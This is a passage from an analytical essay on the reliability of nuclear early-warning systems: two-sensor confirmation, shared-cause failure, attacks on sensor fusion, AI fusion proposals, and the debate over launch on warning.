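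The American errors of 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers that reported sensor data, not in the sensors themselves. A rule that two sensors must agree offers little protection if the computer reporting their agreement is wrong. Officers caught the errors because they could look at the original data or call the people who ran the sensors. In 1985, Marsh described one arrangement that made such checks easier. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received data from the satellites and coastal radars directly as well as through NORAD, so it could compare two separate computations. For the northern radars that would confirm an intercontinental attack, SAC had only NORAD's analysis.

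Training data also caused a false alarm in the Soviet Union. Podvig recounts that in January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The system sent every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, a report of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

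The duty officer in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, often receives credit for preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, officers knew that the new satellites were unreliable, and Soviet rules for retaliation called for more than a satellite report. But Petrov did make a valuable check that no sensor can perform, by asking whether a surprise attack with a handful of missiles made sense. A false report of hundreds of missiles would have passed that test more easily.

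The 1995 alarm exposed a different gap, the lack of an ordinary launch notice. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, notes that the alarm apparently reached the highest levels of command before officers recognised the rocket as harmless. President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his briefcase terminal during the incident, but in a later account Podvig finds no disinterested source to confirm this and thinks it unlikely. The radar had correctly detected a real rocket, larger than any previously launched from that site. The absence of a satellite warning would not have been very reassuring, because Russia's satellites at the time could not detect missiles launched at sea. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

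### Why a second sensor helps Russia less

Russia also has both early-warning satellites and radar, but geography gives it much less time to use them. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, compared the flight and detection times of missiles fired in each direction. In most scenarios, the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might not have it until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10.

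Russia would have less warning time than the United States for two reasons. American radars in Greenland and Britain are far forward along the routes that Russian missiles would take, while Russia's are much closer to the targets they protect and so detect missiles later. American submarines can also fire from waters near Russia, with flight times of about 15 minutes or less, whereas Podvig assumed that Russian submarines would fire from farther away, with flight times of about 25 minutes. This second advantage is not permanent. In 1985, Marsh described Soviet submarines patrolling near American coasts, with missiles that could arrive in about nine to twelve minutes.

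If a Russian launch takes seven minutes, as RAND once estimated for Minuteman, confirmation 10 to 17 minutes before impact leaves three to ten minutes for everything else. Podvig writes in *Russia lost all its early-warning satellites* (2015) that the Soviet Union could never rely fully on dual phenomenology. It developed what he calls a dual phenomenology "of sorts", in which the second confirmation came from instruments that detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

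Podvig argues that the American system is less likely to produce a serious false alarm, but that people may be more likely to act on one because they trust the system more. Russian operators know that their system is unreliable and treat its warnings with suspicion. Repairing the Russian system could therefore increase the risk if confidence in it grew faster than its performance. Supporters of an upgrade reply that, in a crisis, better sensors would reassure Russian leaders that no attack was under way.

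Podvig's argument is plausible for peacetime, and the Soviet false alarms support it, but it looks weaker now than in 2006. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against its territory as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. Podvig doubts that the wording reveals how Russian commanders would behave. But if they did intend to act on such data, the operators' mistrust would be a weak safeguard, particularly in a crisis when an attack already seemed likely.

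### Russia's sensors in 2025 and 2026

Even specialists are uncertain how much of the Russian system works. Its current warning satellites, called Tundra, are more capable than the older ones because they can apparently detect missiles against the background of the Earth. *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025), a post on Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, counted three working satellites in March 2025, down from four in January 2024. In late December 2025, *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) suggested that only one was still working. Podvig inferred this from the satellites' orbits, because the others seemed to have stopped making the regular corrections that a working satellite needs.

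Four days later he partly withdrew the finding. *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) explains that the test worked well for the older generation of satellites, which had to hold very precise positions, but may not suit Tundra. Other observers pointed out that four satellites had kept roughly to their expected tracks and had all begun drifting west at about the same time, which looked more like a planned manoeuvre than four simultaneous failures. One observer had also picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation. Podvig found this fairly convincing but still had doubts, and expected the situation to become clearer within a few months. His *Blog archive* lists no newer assessment of the satellites as of early December 2026.

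Even by the optimistic count, the system has far fewer satellites than planned. Four satellites can probably watch all potential launch areas continuously, according to the site's *Early warning* page, but reliable detection would probably take all ten planned satellites.

The public record on the radars is also incomplete. Podvig's *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (August 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone attack in May 2024 appears to have damaged both radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, and that outsiders do not know whether they are working again. Reports also described an attack on the radar at Orsk three days later, but it is unclear whether it caused any damage. At Olenegorsk, whose radar detected the Norwegian rocket in 1995, a replacement looked nearly complete in a 2021 satellite image, but the status of both the old and new radars is uncertain. The *Early warning*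 page, however, still lists Armavir, Orsk and the old Olenegorsk radar as operational.

Missing sensors do not create false alarms by themselves. Podvig argues that the satellite losses need not be worrying, because Russia has never depended on satellites as heavily as the United States. Russia had already lost all its working warning satellites in late 2014. But if the Armavir radars are out of service, a false satellite report of missiles from the direction they cover would be harder to disprove quickly. If the satellites are failing, operators would have no earlier data from them to compare with a radar alarm like the one in 1995.

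### Cruise missiles, bombers and drones

Dual phenomenology works because a ballistic missile first burns brightly and then climbs high enough for distant radars to detect. Aircraft and cruise missiles don't reliably do either. Satellites sometimes detect a jet's afterburner, but most air-breathing engines are far fainter than a large rocket. The horizon formula above gives a ground radar a range of about 360 kilometres against a bomber at an altitude of 10 kilometres, but only about 25 kilometres against a cruise missile at 50 metres. At 900 kilometres an hour, the cruise missile would cover that distance in less than two minutes.

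Marsh noted in 1985 that the United States had no policy for dealing with cruise missile launches. The 2011 instruction also deals mainly with ballistic missiles, although NORAD is responsible for warning of aircraft as well. Hayes doubts that the system can provide early warning of cruise missiles, drones and other autonomous vehicles, even with newer technology. Other sensors, such as airborne radar and fighter patrols, can fill some of the gap. Officers may have hours to identify bombers, which are slow, but they would not have that long to identify a cruise missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

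The gap has mattered more since Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024. The new text adds a possible ground for nuclear use: reliable data on a massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means", which Podvig reads as including aircraft and cruise missiles. It does not explicitly require the attacking weapons to be nuclear. Podvig is confident that Russia can detect a ballistic missile attack, but writes only that it "may" be able to detect a massive air attack. A Russian leader could therefore have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons over a swarm of drones or cruise missiles, without the two-sensor check that exists for ballistic missiles.

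## Do two sensors still protect when one adversary can reach both?

Two sensors still expose an intruder who can falsify only one of them. If the same intruder can reach both, their agreement is far weaker evidence than it appears, and better sensors cannot compensate for that. Marsh's estimate of 19,500 years between joint false alarms assumed that the sensors' errors were independent, so even a small chance that both are corrupted together invalidates it.

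### The limit set by a shared cause

Suppose that during an hour without an attack, the satellites have a probability *p*₁ of reporting one anyway, and the radars a probability *p*₂. If these errors are independent, the chance that both report a false attack is *p*₁*p*₂. Now add a probability *c* of a common cause, meaning a single fault or intruder that makes both wrong together. The chance of a joint false alarm becomes

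*F* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*₁*p*₂ ≈ *p*₁*p*₂ + *c*.

The strength of an alarm as evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the alarm is during a real attack than without one. If both sensors detect a real attack with probability *d*, the ratio is

*L* = *d* / *F* ≤ 1 / *c*.

The limit holds because *d* cannot exceed 1 and *F* cannot fall below *c*, so even sensors with no errors of their own could not exceed it. The odds of an attack after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by *L*.

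The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per hour, and two sensors together confirm 90 per cent of real attacks. For simplicity, the table also uses 90 per cent for three sensors.

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | Shared cause, *c* | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, independent sensors | 1 in a million | 0 | 900,000 | 47% |
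| Quiet day, one intruder can reach both | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 8,900 | 0.9% |
| The same, plus a third sensor within the intruder's reach | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| The same, plus a third sensor out of reach | 1 in a million | 0.0001 for the first two | 8.9 million | 90% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 8,900 | 99% |
| Crisis, with an intruder more likely to act | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 90 | 48% |

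The first two rows are easier to follow as waiting times. One in a million per hour is about once in 114 years. With independent sensors, real attacks and joint false alarms are both that rare, so an alarm is about equally likely to be either. A shared cause with *c* = 0.0001 produces a false alarm about every 14 months, or about a hundred for each real attack.

A state gets the full benefit of two sensors only if it keeps *c* well below *p*₁*p*₂, which is one in a million here. Even a shared cause a thousand times rarer than either sensor's own false alarms would double the number of joint false alarms. Defenders of the present system can fairly answer that satellites and radars have little in common, but it is difficult to see how anyone could establish by testing that a shared failure happens less than once a century.

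A third sensor is extremely valuable unless the intruder who can reach the first two can reach it as well, in which case it is nearly useless. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found that extra agreement can weaken a case. In one of its examples, witnesses at a police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. If one line-up in ten thousand is so badly run that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Witnesses at a properly run line-up often disagree, so a long run of agreement starts to suggest a bad one.

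Missile warning differs in that good sensors usually agree about a real attack, and two are too few for their agreement to look suspicious. With a dozen sensors, officers might reasonably wonder why none had missed a missile or placed a launch point slightly wrong, but a careful forger would include a few such errors.

### Why an adversary would wait for a crisis

Leaders are more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis, so an adversary who wants to fake an attack gains by waiting for a crisis. In the table, the crisis raises the chance that the same alarm is real from 0.9 per cent to 99 per cent. These figures do not settle whether any such probability could justify a launch.

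The 99 per cent is also too high if *c* rises in a crisis, as it probably would. That is when a prepared intruder has most reason to act and commanders are most tempted to drop time-consuming checks. In the last row of the table, *c* is 1 in 100 and the alarm is about as likely to be false as true. A leader could not tell from the alarm itself which row applies.

Past reliability would not help much either, because an intruder who saves a forgery for a crisis causes no false alarms beforehand. Decades of good performance therefore measure only the accidental part of *c*.

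Leaders who take this seriously risk the opposite error of ignoring a genuine alarm. If they believed *c* was 1 in 100 on a quiet day, the alarm would raise their estimate of the chance of attack only from one in a million to about one in 11,000, probably too little for them to act. A state planning a first strike might therefore benefit if its victim discovered an intrusion, even if the intruder had falsified nothing.

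### How many sources does a defender need?

Probabilities are poorly suited to describing an opponent who chooses when to act. Engineers who work on secure state estimation, the problem of determining what a system is doing when someone has falsified some of its sensors, usually consider the worst case instead. They assume the adversary can corrupt any *s* sources and calculate how many sources the defender needs.

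If all the sensors measure the same thing and an adversary corrupts *s* of them, detecting the falsification takes at least *s* + 1 sensors, because one uncorrupted sensor must remain to contradict the rest. Correcting it takes at least 2*s* + 1, because the uncorrupted sensors must outnumber the corrupted ones. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) derives a more general rule from the theory of error-correcting codes. If a defender could lose any θ sensors and still determine the system's state from the others, the full set can detect up to θ corrupted sensors and correct any number below (θ + 1)/2. With *n* fully redundant sensors, θ is *n* − 1, which gives the two simpler rules.

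For satellites and radar, treated as two sources, the consequences are stark:

| Sources | One falsified | Two falsified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detectable, not correctable | Neither |
| 3 | Correctable | Detectable, not correctable |
| 5 | Correctable | Correctable |

When satellites report missiles and radars report nothing, officers know that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. Under the American rule, one kind of sensor alone supports only a low-confidence assessment, so conflicting reports are treated more like a false alarm than an attack. An intruder must therefore falsify both kinds to create a high-confidence false attack, but needs to silence only one to keep a real attack from being confirmed. If leaders acted on either sensor alone, an intruder could create a false attack by falsifying one kind, but would have to silence both to hide a real one.

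Better software cannot remove this limit. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, showed that nobody can reliably reconstruct the true state once an adversary controls half the sensors or more. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper about software that controls radio networks, explains that with too few sources, a true state and a false one fit the data equally well, so no calculation on those data can tell them apart. An AI system would face the same limit as a human analyst unless it had information from another source.

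An intruder who can reach both sensors can attempt false data injection, which means altering readings so that they still fit the defender's model of the system. The difficulty of forging matching satellite and radar reports protects the present warning system more than the number of sensors does.

Three features of missile warning make the textbook numbers optimistic. Satellites alone cover the first minutes of an attack, so even one falsified source could go undetected until the radars can check it. Sensor noise also makes even uncompromised sensors disagree slightly. Mishra and colleagues' method needs a long enough run of data to tell noise from tampering, but a missile alarm lasts only minutes. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) notes that researchers often assume the set of attacked sensors is fixed, because taking control of a sensor is slow compared with the process it measures.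 That assumption is reasonable during a half-hour alarm, but an adversary may have spent years taking control of sensors beforehand.

Counting sources also requires tracing the routes an intruder could use to reach them. If five radars send their data through one computer, a broken antenna affects only one radar, but an intruder in the computer can falsify the data from all five, so they count as one source against that intruder. This is why the 1979 training tape could imitate an entire attack.

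The problem is harder when several command posts must reach the same conclusion and an intruder can send each of them a different report. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982. They proved that a group needs at least 3*s* + 1 participants to cope with *s* traitors when messages carry no proof of who wrote them. Unforgeable signatures remove that requirement.

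### What happened when researchers attacked both sensors

The best public experiments on this question are on self-driving cars, because researchers can buy the sensors and publish the results. Many of these cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Their designers have generally assumed that an attacker cannot fool both at once.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption by altering the shape of ordinary objects such as traffic cones, since shape affects both a photograph and a laser reflection. In 100 recorded driving scenes, the fusion software from two open-source driving systems failed to detect three types of altered object more than 90 per cent of the time. In a miniature test with printed objects and real sensors, camera and lidar both missed the object at 85 to 90 per cent of the 20 positions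 tested. A simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

Others have since extended the result. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an experiment in which one type of object fooled lidar, camera and radar together. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies published from 2019 to 2025 and found that most attacked one sensor at a time. They found no defences that consider whether the sensors are consistent with one another. They also simulated a combined attack that made a car's software perceive an obstacle that was not there. This resembles a false warning of a nuclear attack, whereas the 2021 experiment resembles hiding a real one.

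These results transfer only partly to missile warning. Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the software in full and could place one object in front of sensors mounted on the same car. Satellites and radars observe a missile at different stages of its flight, often from thousands of kilometres apart, and no adversary can buy a copy of the system to practise on. But the experiments still undermine the general belief that sensors that rely on different physics must fail separately, and they suggest that the software joining the sensors deserves as much scrutiny as the sensors themselves.

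### How AI can turn two witnesses into one

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main methods. In late fusion, software draws a conclusion from each sensor and then merges the conclusions. In early fusion, it merges the raw or lightly processed data first, so there may never be separate satellite and radar conclusions to compare.

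Late fusion can also hide a disagreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that satellite data make an attack 100 times more likely and radar data do the same. The software treats the two as independent and multiplies them to get a combined score of 10,000. Now suppose an intruder forges satellite data that make an attack seem 100,000 times more likely, while the radar detects nothing, which makes an attack seem ten times less likely. The combined score is again 10,000. A rule requiring each sensor to confirm the attack would accept the first case and reject the second, but an officer who sees only the combined score cannot tell them apart.

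China may be moving toward this kind of system. It has built large radars and infrared satellites for early warning counterstrike, its emerging form of launch on warning. These would support dual phenomenology, but having them does not establish that commanders must wait for both kinds of sensor. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an April study for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that this safeguard is probably absent.

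They base this on Chinese military and technical writing. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a leading military textbook, stresses rapid response and says very little about false alarms. An earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing real attacks. A research director in China's Rocket Force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command procedures. Researchers with military ties, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have published designs that fuse several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster.

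There is evidence on the other side. A writer in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation, and Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, has argued that higher nuclear readiness makes false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation and do not claim high confidence about its confirmation rules. Their case depends heavily on what Chinese authors leave out. But governments have good reasons to keep launch procedures secret, and engineers writing about target recognition have little reason to mention them, so the study is better evidence of what Chinese researchers want to build than of what commanders would require before a launch.

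Signs that would suggest the opposite, according to Richter and Tom, include separate algorithms that each assess data from a single type of sensor, and a fused result that serves only as advice to the operators, not as the basis for nuclear use.

### The Pentagon's request for a fusion system

The United States also wants fusion, though so far for a different purpose. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the American military, asked companies for AI software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Under DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* call, the software must display data within five seconds of their arrival, and preferably within two. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the project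 in missile defence, where crews must decide quickly which targets deserve scarce interceptors.

The call does not mention nuclear warning, and it would be wrong to present it as a plan to let AI judge a nuclear attack. But a successful product could plausibly spread from missile defence to nuclear warning, because both involve detecting many of the same objects and the American nuclear system already shares much of its equipment with conventional forces.

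DIU sensibly requires the software to show its reasoning, attach a confidence score to its results and record where its data came from. But the software must also support fully automated workflows, as well as those with a person in charge. Full automation may be reasonable for intercepting a missile that is about to land, since wasting an interceptor does far less harm than missing a warhead. The same settings would be dangerous in a system that informs decisions about nuclear launch.

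When a warning system mixes intelligence reports with sensor data, a forged report can count twice. The software includes it in its score, and an officer who has read the same report then finds the score more believable because of it. A report that would raise the odds of an attack tenfold if counted once would then raise them a hundredfold.

DIU also prefers vendors who can test their systems with synthetic data and simulations. Such tests are essential for an event as rare as a missile attack, but they also put realistic simulated attacks close to operational software, which is how the 1979 false alarm began.

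### The case for fusion

Fusing data from several sensors can make up for what each one misses. Averaging their measurements reduces random error; with four equally good and independent sensors, the error falls by half. A fused system can keep working when one sensor fails. It may also recognise a faint threat that no single sensor would report. If an alert requires a likelihood ratio of 100, two independent sensors that each supply a ratio of 30 would not trigger it separately, but their ratios multiply to 900. This could matter most for cruise missiles and other weapons that produce weak or brief signals.

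AI could also reduce dangerous mistakes. Richter and Tom report that several Chinese analysts expect it to separate real alarms from false ones more accurately and leave leaders more time. If software filtered out more false signals from clouds, reflections and debris, tired officers would face fewer false alarms and might judge the remaining ones better.

The claim that fusion saves time is less convincing for ballistic missiles. By Marsh's estimates, most of the delay before two-sensor confirmation comes from waiting for the radar, and faster software cannot help a radar detect a missile below the horizon. Fusion would save several minutes only if commanders trusted an early result enough to act before the radar could contradict it, which would mean giving up dual phenomenology.

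Fusing satellite and radar data helps against noise and failed equipment, but much less against an intruder who can reach the fusion software, because that software becomes a common cause of failure. One way to keep most of the benefits is to display the fused result beside separate satellite and radar assessments and have the software flag any conflict between them.

### Which remedies reduce the shared risk?

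The most direct remedy is to assess the data from each type of sensor separately. One team would assess the satellite data with its own program, another team would assess the radar data with a different program, and neither would see the other's conclusion until it had reached its own. This would stop a fault in one program from corrupting both conclusions. It would also make warning somewhat slower and less sensitive to faint threats, and it would not protect against an intruder at the later step where someone combines the two conclusions for the president.

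Traceable, signed data would help there. A sensor station can attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, which lets anyone later in the chain check that the message came from that station and that nobody has changed it. Signed times and sequence numbers would also expose missing messages or replayed recordings of an earlier, quieter day. But a signature doesn't prove that a reading is true. A satellite with fooled sensors would still sign its false report, and so would a station whose computer an intruder already controlled.

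Signatures also depend on cryptography, which looks less secure than it did a year ago. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the affected methods, but they said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

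Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to those standards and to list every digital signature they rely on. It warned that some signatures built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update. This is especially worrying for satellites and remote radar stations, which stay in service for many years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027. That rule does not fix equipment already in use.

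In separate work, Anthropic found a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics underlying ML-DSA, the main new signature standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack is far from practical and that the move to the new standards should continue. The group recommends systems that let operators replace the cryptography quickly, and hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics.

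Nobody outside government knows whether nuclear warning networks use any of the affected methods. But the episode shows that if satellites and radars sign their data with the same method, anyone who breaks it can forge both streams, and the signatures become a common cause of failure. Hybrid signatures would make forging both harder, as would signing the two streams with unrelated methods.

Buying software from different makers gives only limited protection. When Cao and colleagues designed an object to fool one fusion program, it also fooled others about 75 per cent of the time. If the same proportion applied to a shared intruder in the earlier example, *c* would fall from 0.0001 to 0.000075, and the chance that a quiet-day alarm was real would rise only from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent. Tests with road objects are only a rough guide to missile warning, and an intruder who exploits a coding error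 might succeed much less often against a second program. Still, different companies may train their systems on the same data or build on the same AI model, so buyers would have to check for this as well as choosing different suppliers.

A state could also protect a few sources exceptionally well. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes an algorithm for choosing which sensors to protect so that an attacker has to corrupt more of the others. The table of invented numbers suggests why this could be worthwhile. Adding a third sensor out of the intruder's reach raised the chance that an alarm was real from 0.9 to 90 per cent, while adding one within reach barely changed that chance.

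Access to raw readings has the best historical record, since officers used it to expose the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But it works only if the readings arrive by a route the intruder does not control. Pentagon testers have shown that intruders can manipulate what operators see on their screens, so a button that displays "raw data" from the same network might add nothing. A telephone call over a separate line to someone at the radar site would be better, if that person can interpret the original signals without the suspect software. The call might take two or three minutes, which officers could probably spare during an intercontinental attack but not when a submarine fires from near the coast.

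## What changes if a state refuses to launch on warning?

A state that refuses to launch on warning does not have to decide within minutes whether its sensors are right. A false warning, even a skillfully forged one, therefore cannot start a nuclear war by itself. But a real attack may destroy weapons the state could have fired. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how likely a warning is to be real and how bad it would be to launch on a false one or wait out a real one.

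### How sure would a leader have to be?

Suppose an alarm leaves a leader believing, with probability *p*, that an attack is under way. Let *C* be the harm of launching on a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm of waiting if the attack is real. (*L* here is a harm, not a likelihood ratio.) Launching has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C* and waiting has an expected harm of *pL*, so launching early is better only if

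*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *C* is 99 times *L*, the leader would have to be more than 99 per cent sure.

*L* is easy to overestimate. Warheads already in flight will arrive whatever the leader does, so most of the damage from a real attack does not count towards it. *L* includes only what an early launch would have saved or prevented: the loss of the silo missiles, the loss of the chance to give an order before the leader dies, and the damage from any enemy weapons it would have destroyed before they could be used. *C* is close to the harm of an entire nuclear war, because the country struck by mistake would presumably retaliate.

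The Congressional Research Service notes that forces that can survive an attack let a president delay the response, which makes *L* smaller. The ratios below are invented to illustrate this effect.

| What the state would lose by waiting | *C* as a multiple of *L* | Certainty needed to launch | Chance of a false alarm it could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all its weapons | 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
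| Its silo missiles, with some other forces surviving | 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| Its silo missiles, with most of its forces safe | 999 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

The formula also shows how well a state would have to protect its sensors. If a common cause corrupts both kinds of sensor with probability *c* in any hour, an alarm can multiply the odds of an attack by at most 1/*c*. With *C* = 99*L*, those odds have to reach 99 to 1. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, *c* would have to be below about one in 99 million, or less than one joint corruption in 11,000 years. In a crisis that had already raised the chance to 1 in 100, the limit on *c* would loosen to about 1 in 9,800. Even that limit may be hard to meet, because an intruder is most likely to act during a crisis.

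No president will do this calculation during an alert, and nobody can measure *C* or *L*. The more serious objection is that the formula compares only the choices available after an alarm has sounded, whereas defenders of launch on warning mainly hope that having the option will deter an attack.

### The case for keeping the option

The argument for launching on warning began in 1959, when Jerome Wiesner, a scientist advising President Eisenhower, pointed out that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before Soviet warheads destroyed them in their silos. Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) trace the idea over the next two decades. Analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas argued that the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not matter if they landed on empty silos. They also called the chance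 of correlated false alarms in two different warning systems "infinitesimal", which is true only if nothing can corrupt both.

Other officials cared more about what Soviet planners would expect. Harold Brown, later secretary of defence, argued in the early 1970s that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, thought Soviet leaders would notice this ability and that it might deter them. He also wanted the president to have an alternative to riding out the attack and using whatever remained. He suggested firing 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities, though the National Security Archive doubts a strike of that size would have limited escalation.

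In 1975 Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave Moscow uncertain whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, even saw some advantage in appearing irrational. RAND analysts that year wanted the United States to build the capability to launch on warning, so that no attacker could rule it out, but not to announce a policy of using it. They did not think saving the silo missiles was worth such a commitment.

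Defenders of launch on warning also hope to counter decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their communications before they can order a response. If the order might go out first, the attacker has less to gain. But attacks with the shortest flight times leave no time to send the order. A 1981 Pentagon study considered a case in which attacks on the command system began only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. In that case, no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in time, even with American forces on high alert. The Reagan administration then spent heavily on better command systems, but the missiles' flight time still limited how long leaders would have to respond.

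Speed also helps a state destroy enemy weapons before they launch, which strategists call "damage limitation". The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* describes the silo missiles as the part of the American force that can respond most promptly. In the 1960s their main targets included about 600 Soviet bases and missile sites that planners considered urgent. The Arms Control Association argues, however, that Russia and China have more reason to fire early if they expect American missiles to destroy their forces on the ground. On this argument, American targeting raises *L* for Moscow and Beijing.

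### The case against it

Some of the sharpest critics of launch on warning were hawks. Paul Nitze, who spent much of the Cold War warning about Soviet strength, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he conceded that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it. Robert McNamara, as defence secretary, reportedly told an Air Force general that the country would never adopt it, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

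The early sensors gave good reason to worry about false warnings. A White House briefing paper from 1969 reported that half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar were false, and predicted about one false alarm a year from the new warning satellites. An earlier government study had noted that a president could recall bombers launched on a false warning, but not missiles.

By 1978, Pentagon analysts accepted that launching on warning might strengthen deterrence, but they still rejected it as a way to preserve the missile force. To have confidence in this option, the government would need to be able to transfer authority within minutes to a successor who already understood the warning system. The analysts wrote that a president could decide that quickly but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

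William Odom, later a general but then a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, tried to have the option cancelled in the autumn of 1979. It had just entered the American war plan. His memorandum made three objections:

- The warning system was not good enough to establish that the missiles were under attack.
- Planners had aimed the retaliation at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, so it would destroy little of value while inviting a major Soviet response.
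- If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many of the warheads in the second, an effect called fratricide.

The objections to the targets and to fratricide would apply even if the warning were perfect. They mean that launching early achieves less than it seems to, which makes *L* smaller. The training-tape alarm a few weeks later only partly supported Odom's worry about warning, because satellite data also helped officers discover the mistake. Odom's memorandum probably went no further than his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

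In 2015 two retired generals, James Cartwright and Vladimir Dvorkin, jointly urged the United States and Russia to abandon launch on warning because a crisis makes errors more likely and leaders readier to believe them (Common Dreams, *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk*). Cartwright had commanded American nuclear forces, and Dvorkin, a Russian major general, had become an arms control researcher. They argued that deterrence would not suffer, since each country had forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) added that a sensible leader would not respond immediately to a report of one or a few missiles, but that nobody can guarantee good sense within minutes, under the stress of a confrontation.

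The two camps disagree more about what deters an attacker than about false alarms. If the threat of submarine retaliation is enough, saving the silo missiles adds little and the critics of launch on warning are right. They seem to be right about the United States, which keeps a large part of its force at sea. Their case is less clear for a country that would have few surviving forces or whose commanders could not communicate with them.

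### Official policy in Washington and Moscow

The American position is a compromise. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the country keeps the ability to launch while a nuclear attack is under way but does not rely on it for a credible response. Under the guidance, planners must keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack, but the silo missiles, which create most of that pressure, stay on daily alert.

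This guidance is now being revised. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in March 2026 that there would be no formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. A less formal strategy review is taking its place. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) predicts that this review will emphasize tactical weapons and limited strikes, and may give damage limitation a smaller role. A smaller role for damage limitation would give Russia and China somewhat less reason to fire on warning, even if American launch procedures stayed the same. More tactical weapons could have the opposite effect by making a regional crisis more likely to turn nuclear.

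The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) permits but does not require nuclear use when there is reliable data on a missile launch. It also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles.

Another condition that matters almost as much for corrupted warning is hostile action against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The text does not mention computer networks, but an intrusion into the warning system could plausibly qualify. Russian leaders who discovered an intruder might then have a stated ground for nuclear use before any sensor had reported a missile.

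On November 19, 2026, after meeting in Shenzhen, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The announcement contained no promise about launching on warning, but the dialogue gives the three states a place to discuss it.

### The Soviet alternative

Soviet planners may have found a middle course. The evidence comes from comments that Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s, wrote in a copy of a book on Russia's strategic forces. Podvig later translated two of them.

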